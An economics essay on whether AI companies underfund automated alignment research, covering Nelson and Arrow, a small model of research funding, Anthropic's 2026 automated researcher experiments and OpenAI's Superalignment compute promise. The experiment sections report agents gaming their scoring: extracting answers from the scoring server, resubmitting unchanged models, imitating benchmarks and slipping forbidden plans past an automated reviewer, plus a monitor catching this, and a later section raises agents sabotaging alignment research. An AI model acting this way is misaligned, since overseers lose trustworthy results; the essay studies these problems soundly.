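# Will markets underinvest in automated alignment research relative to capabilities?

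## Why economists expect markets to underfund research, and how that applies to AI safety

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including when people cannot easily check the result. It is needed because training adjusts billions of numbers in a system until its outputs score well on some measure, and that measure only approximates what the developers want. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert survey of the science, notes for example that developers often train chatbots to produce answers that people rate highly, and that several widely used chatbots have ended up agreeing with their users whether or not the users are right.

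Capabilities research is work meant mainly to make AI systems do more, or do it more cheaply. Leading AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do both capabilities and alignment research, and the line between the two is blurry.

In automated alignment research, AI agents propose ideas, run experiments and analyse results, while people set the goals and check the work. Anthropic ran such experiments in 2026. Alignment research used to be limited by how many trained people a company could hire. Once agents do most of the labour, the main input is computing power, which the company could instead use to train its next model or serve paying customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) starts from this rivalry and cites Anthropic's description of its own compute as "a single, fungible pool". The amount of automated alignment research therefore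 increasingly depends on how a few commercial companies divide their chips. Economists have had a theory of such decisions since about 1960, and it predicts that companies will do too little research.

### Nelson and Arrow

In "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959), the economist Richard Nelson argued that profit alone draws too few resources into basic research. A firm funds research up to the point where the last dollar spent brings a dollar back to the firm. But the benefits of basic research tend to appear in places nobody predicted, often years later and often in industries where the sponsor sells nothing, so the sponsor captures only a little of the research's value to society. Nelson allowed a partial exception for companies with a very wide range of products, which have a better chance of using whatever the research finds.

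Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gave the argument its general form. Research produces information, which is hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge what it is worth until they have it, and by then they have it for nothing. Any one buyer can also copy it and undercut the seller. Patents help, but using a discovery tends to reveal it, and employees take what they know to their next employer. Arrow gives the example of a metal that elaborate tests show to be heat-resistant. Everyone who uses the metal for that property should pay the tester something. So should another inventor who hears the news and tries chemically related metals, and anyone who profits from what that inventor finds. No patent law could identify everyone who should pay.

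Risk makes the underfunding worse. A firm cannot insure a research project against failure, because insurance would weaken its incentive to succeed. The closest substitute is a large corporation that runs many projects, each small relative to its revenue, so that profits from the successful ones cover losses from the rest.

Information costs almost nothing to pass on, so the ideal price for a finished discovery is zero, but at that price nobody would be paid to make the next one. A firm that keeps the value of its discovery through secrecy or a patent does so by stopping others from using it. Arrow expected underinvestment to be greatest in basic research, which is useful only as an input to other research. Such research is the hardest to charge for, and its value is the easiest to underestimate.

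Much alignment work is valuable mainly as a basis for further research. For example, a technique for reading a model's internal states is useful mainly to people who will build further techniques on it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, holds that spillovers and large upfront costs are probably leaving exploratory safety research undersupplied, though it concedes that nobody knows how much of the work ahead is exploratory and how much is incremental. A better filter on one company's chatbot is incremental, and Arrow's argument that markets underfund research applies much less to it.

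The best-known modern estimate of the gap between the social and private returns to R&D comes from a 2013 study by Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen, which covered American companies between 1981 and 2001. They measured how similar each pair of firms was in technology and in the products they sold. A firm tends to gain when firms with similar technology do more research, and to lose when its product rivals do. Combining both effects, they estimated that an extra dollar of R&D returns about 55 percent a year to society and about 21 percent to the firm that spent it. A later update by Brian Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, with data into the 2010s, found a ratio nearer four to one. These figures are averages over all kinds of corporate R&D and don't measure AI safety research directly, but they show that the gap is large even for research that companies choose to do.

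The Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank, disputes the case for public funding partly on historical grounds. It argues that Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, called for peacetime money in 1945 when he feared losing his corps of government scientists, and that he took his reasoning from Francis Bacon. Bush's motives do not affect the estimates above. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of government support for computing, examines several serious theoretical objections to subsidy but keeps the presumption that markets alone spend too little on research.

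A more useful objection is that companies already pay for a great deal of research. An online essay, *R&D is a huge externality, so why do markets do so much*, puts private spending at $463 billion a year, against $138 billion of public money. Markets can spend this much and still underfund research. Profit also has a strong effect on which research gets funded. *The Economics of Invention*, a survey Nelson published in 1959, the same year as his better-known paper, attributes much of the difference in how fast technologies advance to where firms saw profit. For AI, the worry is mostly about which research gets funded, since nobody thinks the industry is short of research money overall.

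Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, stood by most of his original paper but thought that describing universities as a remedy for market failure explained them poorly. He had also assumed that basic researchers take little interest in practical uses, but his own study of the transistor changed his mind. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories, a corporate laboratory, built an amplifier that worked, though not in the way they had predicted, and the puzzle led Shockley to new theory and a Nobel Prize. Alignment research often begins in a similar way, with deep questions that come up because a product misbehaves, and the company that makes the product has its own reasons to pay for some of the answers.

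### Spillovers, external harm and business stealing

People who say that AI companies will underinvest in safety often run together several different mechanisms.

The mechanism Nelson and Arrow described is knowledge spillover, in which research benefits others who did not pay for it. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998), when other firms use a discovery for free, society's return on the research rises but the discoverer's return stays the same. For example, if Anthropic publishes a method for detecting when a model is lying, OpenAI can use it the following week.

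External harm, meaning damage to people other than the company whose decision caused it, would reduce safety spending even if every discovery stayed secret. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an AI agent that diverts part of a firm's computing capacity to a task nobody authorised. The firm's output and profit fall, so its owners have a reason to care. When the diversion also hurts other firms, investors in AI capacity may not count all of the losses. The harm from most AI risks is similarly split between the company responsible and others. If a coding agent deletes a customer's database, its maker loses the customer, but when a model helps a stranger make fake intimate images of someone, the victim is harmed much more than the model's maker.

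Business stealing is the part of a company's gain from research that it takes from rivals and that adds nothing to society's total. If a slightly better model moves a billion dollars of contracts from one laboratory to another, the winner counts the billion as a return on research, but customers gain only the slight improvement. Business stealing therefore has the opposite effect from spillovers, and it can raise spending on capabilities research above the social optimum.

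*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the last two. It models three laboratories racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each gains from arriving first. A catastrophe at any one of them wipes out the stakes of all three, but each laboratory counts only its own third of the hazard it adds when choosing its speed. They finish in 18 months when racing, and would take 69 under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. If racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, removing the contest to be first, while each laboratory still ignores the others' losses, closes more than nine tenths of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. If the chance is 25 percent, it closes 69 percent. The contest's share of the gap depends on which of the two problems is removed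 first. Averaged over both orders, it is 65 percent in the higher-risk case and 44 percent in the lower-risk one.

These results come from a model with chosen inputs, not from measurement. Gan set the strength of competition so that the model's laboratories would put half their compute into capabilities research, and took the 75 percent figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also holds safety effort fixed, so it can explain excess speed but not the size of the safety budget. Even the common rule serves only the laboratories, because it leaves out losses to everyone else.

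One of its results connects with Arrow's point about spillovers. If every laboratory published its capabilities findings at once, the race in the model would slow to the coordinated pace, since no one could get ahead. The same spillovers that leave safety research underfunded would therefore ease the race in capabilities research.

### A small model

A few lines of algebra show how these forces combine. Let q be the quantity of some kind of research and p its cost per unit. Let its value to society be B ln q, where B sets how valuable the research is and the logarithm makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. Society does best when it maximises

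B ln q − pq.

The extra value of one more unit is B/q, and it is worth buying until that equals p, which gives q = B/p.

The laboratory keeps only a fraction a of the value. This fraction is the appropriability of the research. The laboratory therefore maximises aB ln q − pq and stops at

q = aB/p.

A laboratory that keeps a fraction a of the value of its research buys exactly the fraction a of what society wants. In an invented example with B = 100 and p = 1 for both kinds of research, society wants 100 units of each. If the laboratory keeps a tenth of the value of safety research and half the value of capabilities research, it buys 10 units of safety research and 50 of capabilities research. Business stealing raises a for capabilities, and can lift it above 1, because the laboratory's gain then includes what its rivals lose.

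| Research | a | Laboratory buys | Society wants | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 140 |
| Capabilities, no business stealing | 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 19 |
| Capabilities, with business stealing | 1.2 | 120 | 100 | 2 |

The last column compares the net value, B ln q − pq, at the laboratory's choice and at the best choice. In the middle row, the market underfunds capabilities research too, as Nelson and Arrow would have predicted. In the bottom row, it overfunds that research by a fifth but wastes surprisingly little value, so business stealing hardly matters, judging by this table alone.

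Two changes make it matter. The first is adding external harm. If every unit of capabilities research also does 1 unit of damage to outsiders, the best amount for society is only 100/(1 + 1) = 50 units. A laboratory with a = 0.5 buys that amount because its two errors cancel. With a = 1.2 it buys 120, and the loss is about 52, compared with 2 without the external harm.

Second, suppose the two kinds of research compete for a supply of compute that is fixed for now at 60 units. Before business stealing, the laboratory gives 10 units to safety and 50 to capabilities. When business stealing raises a for capabilities to 1.2, the laboratory divides the compute in the ratio 0.1 to 1.2, and safety gets 4.6 units. Safety research is as valuable as before, but it loses compute because the chips have become more valuable for capabilities research. If the laboratory could buy as much compute as it wanted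 at a fixed price, safety research would have stayed at 10 units.

The formula also applies to automation. If AI agents halve the cost of both kinds of research, p falls to 0.5 and the laboratory buys 20 units of safety research instead of 10. The socially optimal amount rises to 200. The extra research is welcome, but the laboratory still buys only a tenth of the right amount, because cheaper research does not change a. With this particular value function, the laboratory also spends exactly as much money as before.

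The weakest assumption is that safety and capabilities are separate goods with separate values. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer, began largely as alignment research. It also turned raw language models into products people would pay for. For a laboratory that expects similar commercial returns from its safety work, *a* is far above 0.1.

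### How far alignment knowledge is a public good

A public good is something one party can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop others from using. If alignment knowledge meets both conditions, a is low and the case for outside money is strong. If companies can keep their methods to themselves, the case is less clear.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in the Oxford-led 2025 paper *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, distinguish the inputs to safety research from the knowledge it produces. The inputs are rival and excludable: a chip or a researcher working for one laboratory is not working for another. The knowledge is non-rival, since a method does not wear out with use, but it is partly excludable. A company can restrict a technique for a while through intellectual property, but the researchers expect it to influence practice across the field eventually,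 and they note that papers and code are commonly posted openly.

A company can drop that habit, though. A training method is easier to keep secret than a heat-resistant metal, because the customer sees only the model's behaviour. Secrecy raises a, which gives the company more reason to do the work, but it also brings on the second half of Arrow's trap, with worse effects than usual. Secrecy about a better way to make steel keeps the price of steel higher than it would otherwise be, but if a laboratory keeps a better way to control models secret, its rivals run less controlled models, and some of the resulting accidents harm people who never dealt with either company. The laboratory may suffer too, if an accident elsewhere leads to regulation of the whole industry. It therefore has some reason to share safety methods it already has, but no matching reason to fund their development.

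Protection from a large-scale accident is much closer to a textbook public good than the methods are, because no company can sell it to some bystanders and withhold it from others. Shared tests are also close. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for measuring AI systems, as a public good once it has become a public standard. The paper adds that the cost keeps growing, because old tests stop distinguishing between models as the models improve, and somebody has to pay for harder ones.

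Some safety work also overlaps with capabilities research. Blomquist and colleagues list monitoring tools, testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms among the safety work that is separate from capabilities. They classify technical alignment research and scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems on tasks too large or too hard for people to check unaided, as closely tied to capabilities. Automated alignment research is aimed largely at this second kind of work. The overlap gives companies a reason to fund it, since a method that also improves the product pays for itself, but discourages them from publishing the method, since rivals could use it to improve their own products. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that the label "public good" can backfire, because a company has less reason to produce safety results if everyone expects it to pay for them and give them away.

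They borrow one more idea from the economist Mancur Olson, which weakens the pessimistic view. A member of a group may be so large, and have so much at stake, that it pays for the public good alone, even though the others benefit without paying. They are thinking of states, but a dominant AI laboratory with a huge valuation to protect might also fit the description. The closer the industry is to an even race among several firms, the less any of them fits it.

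Alignment research seems to range from nearly a private good, such as work that makes an agent follow a paying customer's instructions, to nearly a public good, such as work on models nobody has built yet or on dangers that would fall mostly on outsiders.

### What the International AI Safety Reports say

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, lists market failure among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. Many potential harms fall on third parties, and companies have less incentive to invest in preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Firms that spend heavily on reducing risk may also lose ground to faster competitors, and holding back a model for more testing can reduce their market share. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the report finds limited evidence on how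 well those work over the long term.

The January 2025 edition relied on a more general argument. Developing a leading model is very expensive, while serving one more user costs little. Markets with that structure tend to produce competitive pressure that discourages spending on safety, particularly where a product gains value as more people use it. The edition also acknowledged that direct studies were lacking. The experts agree on a plausible mechanism with precedents in other industries, but nobody had measured how strong it is in AI, which limits how much weight their agreement deserves.

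The mechanism also has known exceptions. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) predicts that companies in a race will invest less in responsible development, because speed is worth more when they have competitors. But it also notes that other mechanisms can raise the minimum level of product safety to one that regulators and consumers generally accept.

### Three meanings of "underinvest"

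The word has at least three meanings in this debate, and people who disagree about AI companies are sometimes just using different ones.

Underinvestment can mean that safety gets a small share of a laboratory's research compute, staff or money. In 2023, for example, OpenAI promised safety research a fifth of the compute it had secured by then. Measuring the share requires a laboratory's accounts and an agreed definition of safety research. The definition is harder to get, since Gan notes that outsiders have difficulty telling safety work from capabilities work. A low share is also weak evidence of underinvestment in any other sense. In the small model, business stealing cut safety's share of all research from 17 percent to 8 percent, though the laboratory still bought the same 10 units of safety research.

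Underinvestment can also mean that spending is below the social optimum, which is what economists usually mean by it. A company could underinvest in this sense even if it devotes a large share of its research spending to safety, or invest enough with a small share. Showing underinvestment requires comparing the cost of one more unit of safety research with its value to everyone, including people who will never be customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen could estimate returns to research from the sales and market values of hundreds of firms. But much of the value of alignment research comes from preventing accidents, and prevented accidents don't appear in sales figures. Any estimate therefore depends on judgments about how likely the accidents are and how much research reduces that likelihood.

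Underinvestment can also mean that the work comes too late. Safety knowledge reduces danger only after researchers have acquired it. In Gan's racing model, a year of safety research at 5 percent of compute cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 months of an 18-month sprint. A laboratory that did all its safety research in the final weeks could report a respectable annual total but gain very little protection. To detect this, an investigator needs to know when a company began work on a problem, when it had a method that worked, and when it started using the models that needed that method.

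## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers: what they cost and who benefits

In the small model, the amount of safety research a laboratory buys depends on the price of the research, p, and the fraction of its value that the laboratory keeps, a. Two experiments that Anthropic published in 2026 give some evidence on both. In each, copies of its model Claude worked on alignment problems for days with little human help, and the researchers reported the hourly cost of that work. Claude was already doing much of the routine labour in Anthropic's alignment research. *Alignment is not solved* says that during 2025 Claude came to write almost all the code for this research and do most of the reading of transcripts, the records of what models did in tests.

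### Weak teachers and strong students

Supervising an AI system requires telling its good work from its bad work, which gets harder once the system knows more about the task than its supervisor does. Researchers can study this problem with today's models by using a small, weak model as the supervisor. The weak model labels training examples, getting many of them wrong, and a stronger model learns from those labels. At worst the strong model performs no better than the weak one, and ideally it performs as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

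The usual score is the performance gap recovered. Suppose the weak teacher gets a fraction W of test questions right, while the strong model gets S after training on correct labels and M after learning from the weak teacher. The score is then

(M − W) / (S − W).

A teacher at 60 percent, a ceiling of 80 percent and a student at 70 percent would give 0.5.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the April 2026 experiment. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best method recovered 0.23 of the gap.

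Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then tried the same problem. Each worked in an isolated computing environment, posted findings to a shared forum, exchanged code with the others, and sent its predictions to a server that returned a score. Nobody told the agents which methods to use, but each began with a different, deliberately vague hint. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, mentions one hint to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internals, and another to reweight the training data. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best method had recovered 0.97 of the gap. Running Claude and training the small models cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

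The hints helped a lot. Without them, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and made less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the people. Making the agents follow a fixed sequence of research steps hurt their results, because they could no longer try an idea in a small test before committing to it.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The two people were tuning other researchers' methods, while the agents could invent their own and worked many more hours. If the people worked eight-hour days, they worked 112 hours between them that week. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in its next experiment, that would be $16,800 before any computing costs, close to the agents' total bill of $18,000. So the agents got a much better result for similar money, but this is weaker evidence that they could match the people's result for less.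 The agents' bill also leaves out the time people spent building the tests. Wen and colleagues put substantial effort into making those tests hard to cheat on.

The agents still cheated. On a set of maths problems, one agent found that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher. On a coding task where the model was supposed to predict whether programs worked, agents ran the programs instead. Some agents extracted the correct answers from the scoring server by submitting the same predictions twice, with one answer flipped, and comparing the scores. Others trained many copies of a model from different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the tests, the agents found new tricks. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was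 around ten for the whole experiment.

Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it caught, and the main result comes from the chat task because cheating was harder there. But the agents could check their scores as often as they liked, so even without cheating they could gradually fit their methods to the test. The 0.97 is probably a little high for that reason.

Tests on new tasks gave mixed results. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on coding, about double the human score for coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 on maths but made the model worse at coding. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods, which had recovered 0.78 on the small models, in the production training of Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the range of chance. The method relies on the model already leaning clearly towards one of the two answers,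 and Sonnet 4's leanings were too weak on production data. The researchers suspect they measured those leanings too crudely, and they tried only this one idea. Still, Anthropic's $18,000 has so far produced methods for small open models and no measurable benefit to the models it sells.

### Ten alignment failures

The second experiment, from August 2026, was closer to a company's everyday safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) picked ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks measure and had agents look for training methods to reduce them. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. They read a literature survey, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, got a score, and tried again.

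As in the April experiment, the score for each benchmark is the model's improvement divided by the distance from its starting score to a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so a method had to work on all of them. The agents were not allowed to copy Claude's behaviour into the small model or to train on benchmark questions. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

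| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Safety gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Games a measure of success and neglects what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Lies under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
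| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

These gains generalised better than those in April. For each of the ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger, and the gains mostly persisted in Petri, an open-source tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Using a variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered, since agents that optimised for only one did not find methods that generalised.

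Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in technical AI safety. Each spent up to eight hours devising a method, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The contest was uneven because the people had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents tried around 150 methods per failure and only the best one counted. The highest of 150 noisy scores partly reflects luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. On deception, the human ideas closed 20 percent of the gap on average, while the agents' best methods closed 85 percent, averaged over several runs. But according to Anthropic, Claude's best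 method on that failure was only 20 percent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find.

They estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. The $4 covers only the use of Claude, whereas April's $22 also included training the small models, so the lower figure does not show that the price fell. Human guidance seems to have added little in this setting. The agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a person's idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

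In the most commercially interesting test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, apparently counting training examples. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of Petri audit used for the final score, and the production procedure presumably has to fix much more than ten failures.

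Cheating was rarer than the April experiment might have suggested. A monitor, also a copy of Opus 4.8, read the records of 1,601 attempted methods and found cheating in 39, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to get a forbidden plan past the automated reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the 39 became a reported result. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, where they tended to state their intentions openly. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating but warns that this might not be true of future models.

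Chen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The benchmarks only approximate misbehaviour in real use, and some failures are too new or too rare to have benchmarks. The researchers did not check whether the improvements survive further heavy training on other tasks, and a method might damage abilities they did not measure. Another version of the paper has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which fits the evidence better.

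### What Anthropic keeps and what others get

If a model can do most of its successor's alignment training in 60 hours, Anthropic saves money on a step that comes before every release and may be able to release sooner. Several of the ten failures are also product defects. A business whose AI agent follows instructions hidden in an email, or makes up facts about a contract, has good reason to switch suppliers.

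Anthropic also gains know-how. Its staff now know that vague hints work better than detailed workflows, and they have seen what kinds of cheating to expect. They have published much of this, but people who have run such experiments usually know more than they write down. Both experiments came partly out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, which lets the company see how potential employees work. Letting researchers publish may also help it recruit, and published safety work supports its reputation as a careful developer, which could help it with customers and governments. These benefits are plausible but hard to quantify.

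Other people get many of the benefits for free. Anthropic released the code and datasets from the April experiment. In August it also released the software that runs the agents, with the stated aim of letting others use it to align their own models. A rival can adapt the software to its own agents without paying Anthropic, though anyone who runs it with Claude pays for the usage. People who never use Claude also benefit if other companies' models become less likely to deceive people or help criminals. These benefits are knowledge spillovers of the kind Nelson and Arrow described, and Anthropic deliberately increased them by releasing its work.

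The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* (1990) that companies pay for research they cannot fully own partly because they need their own researchers to understand and use what others discover.

Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, modelled this idea. Spillovers reduce what a company earns from its own discoveries, which discourages research. But they also increase what it can learn from others, and it can learn only if it does some research itself. In their model the second effect can outweigh the first, in which case spillovers raise an industry's total research spending. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used that term for this ability to learn, which they defined as the ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. It builds up gradually,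 and a company that neglects a field early on may find it hard to catch up later.

This helps explain why a profit-seeking AI company would keep an alignment team even if it expected to lose most of the value of its discoveries. Anthropic's agents relied heavily on other people's research. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods they proposed used a single published technique, in which a model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers. But to learn from the field, a company needs only enough researchers to follow it, and that may be far fewer than society would want.

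Automation could also weaken this motive. In the August experiment, four agents surveyed the published literature before the others began. When Chen and colleagues removed that survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 21 percent of the gap instead of 29. A single run is only suggestive, but the result fits the idea that agents can do some of the learning that used to require experienced staff. If so, a company could cut its alignment team and still use what its rivals publish.

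### What a lower price does to the shortfall

In the earlier model, a lower price leads the laboratory to buy more research but leaves it at the same fraction, a, of what society wants. This result depends on the shape of the value function. With a logarithm, every doubling of research adds the same value as the doubling before it, so there is always more worth doing. Some research programmes are more like building a bridge, where a fixed amount of work is enough and more adds nothing. Suppose a programme takes H hours and is worth V to society once it is finished. It is worth doing if its cost, pH, is less than V. The company counts only its own share of the value, so it pays only if pH is less than aV, which means

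p < aV/H.

A hypothetical programme of one million researcher-hours is worth $500 million to society and $50 million to the company, so a, the ratio of the company's benefit to society's, is 0.1. At $200 an hour, the programme costs $200 million, so society would gain from it but no company would fund it. At $22 an hour, it costs $22 million and the company funds all of it. The shortfall in funding disappears once the price drops below $50 an hour, even though a is still 0.1.

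Many programmes probably fall between these two cases, because a company can do part of the work and the later parts are worth less. Suppose the first hour of the same programme is worth $1,000 to society, and the value of each further hour falls in a straight line to zero at one million hours. The total is still $500 million. At $200 an hour, 800,000 hours are worth their price to society, but the company buys none, because even the first hour is worth only $100 to it. At $22 an hour, 978,000 hours are worth their price to society, and the company buys 780,000. The shortfall drops from all of the hours worth buying to about a fifth of them.

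So cheap research can greatly narrow the gap where the work is finite. But these examples have an agent-hour replacing a human hour, which may not happen in practice. If agents need three hours to do what a person does in one, that work costs $66, and the company doesn't fund the all-or-nothing programme. Checking the work also costs money. If a person paid $150 an hour spends 12 minutes reviewing each agent-hour, the cost rises from $22 to $52, which is also too much for the company to fund the programme.

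The price of computing power could also change. For a lab short of chips, the cost of an agent-hour is whatever the chips would have earned in another use. That cost rises if agents make capabilities research more productive as well.

### Which alignment work agents can do

Twelve minutes of checking might be enough when a benchmark supplies the score, but for other alignment work, a person could spend weeks checking and still get it wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, make this argument in detail in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026).

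They are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Laboratories cannot safely put a dangerous model in a position to do serious harm to see what it does, so they test it in artificial situations or study weaker models. They then have to judge what they can conclude from the results about real use, and no benchmark can settle that for them.

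Combining many pieces of evidence is just as hard. As an invented example, suppose that ten studies all find a new model safe and that each has a 30 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. But if all ten rest on one assumption about how models work, and that assumption has a 5 percent chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong is at least 5 percent. Bowkis and colleagues worry that agents will produce large volumes of research with hidden connections like this, partly because copies of one model have the same training and so tend to share blind spots.

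Human researchers make mistakes like these too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to spot. Training with human feedback rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that survive are mostly ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test for secret scheming "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake.

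The argument assumes that the agents are not sabotaging the research. Bowkis and colleagues treat sabotage as a separate danger, since a scheming agent could undermine the research meant to align its successors.

Bowkis and colleagues say capabilities research has less of this problem, because it mostly targets things that are easy to measure. Automation may therefore lower the price of capabilities research much further than the price of hard-to-check alignment research. If the first price falls tenfold and the second stays the same, a laboratory in the small model does ten times as much capabilities research and no more of the hard alignment work, even though its safety budget hasn't shrunk. Chen and colleagues similarly worry that, with their own method, alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities. The hardest failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment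 would take far longer than 30 minutes.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that useful automated research depends on institutional capacity, which more intelligent models do not supply. It challenges the more optimistic view of some researchers and forecasters, who expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months once AI systems are good enough to do it. If the paper is right, cheap agents would mainly help laboratories that had already prepared for them. The April experiment offers some support because people needed substantial effort to build its tests, and Wen and colleagues concluded that designing evaluations was becoming the main bottleneck.

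The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already given some grounds for optimism in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He pointed out that capabilities researchers face some of the same difficulties, because agents that cheat on tests or flatter their supervisors are also bad at building AI systems. Such agents can't be trusted to design a product or look for a cancer treatment either, so companies have strong commercial reasons to learn how to check AI work that has no simple score. Some of what they learn should carry over to alignment. In the model, *a* is high for general methods of evaluation.

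Carlsmith also thinks that much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people are fairly good at judging. He worries more about conceptual work, such as anticipating dangers that nobody can test for yet, where researchers can do little except think and argue. He hopes that agents can first do a great deal of experimental research on how to evaluate AI work, and that people can then use the results to check agents' conceptual work.

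He thinks this reassurance has limits. A company whose capabilities experiment fails usually loses some time and money and can try again, but a mistake in the safety case for a very powerful model might be impossible to undo. Companies might also solve the evaluation problem only after building much more dangerous systems. He warns that even a laboratory with capable and trustworthy research agents could fail by not giving them enough computing power, staff and money.

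## How much compute OpenAI and Anthropic have given to safety

How a company has treated safety research so far is some evidence of whether it would deny its alignment agents the chips they need. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given a figure for the compute that goes to safety research. OpenAI's is a promise it made in 2023, and Anthropic's is a measurement it published in 2026.

### OpenAI's promise

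In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date", to be used over four years (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

The words "secured to date" limit the promise to computing power OpenAI had already obtained by July 2023. Quartz left out this limit and described the promise as 20 percent of the company's computing power. The difference grows as OpenAI buys more chips. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on compute grows about threefold a year. If its compute grew at the same rate, the 2023 stock would be a ninth of the total after two years, and the promised 20 percent of that stock would be about 2 percent of the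 total. The promise would cover more computing power if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The phrase also doesn't specify how much the team would get in any one year.

In May 2024, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI had never allocated the compute. According to Quartz's summary of that report, the company's leaders repeatedly turned down requests for chips, and the team's budget never came close to 20 percent. *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's summary of a New Yorker investigation, gives the team's share as 1 to 2 percent. If OpenAI's compute tripled each year, a fifth of the July 2023 stock would still have been about 8 percent of the total ten months later. So if the 1 to 2 percent is right and refers to all of OpenAI's compute, the team was getting much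 less than even the narrow reading of the promise implied.

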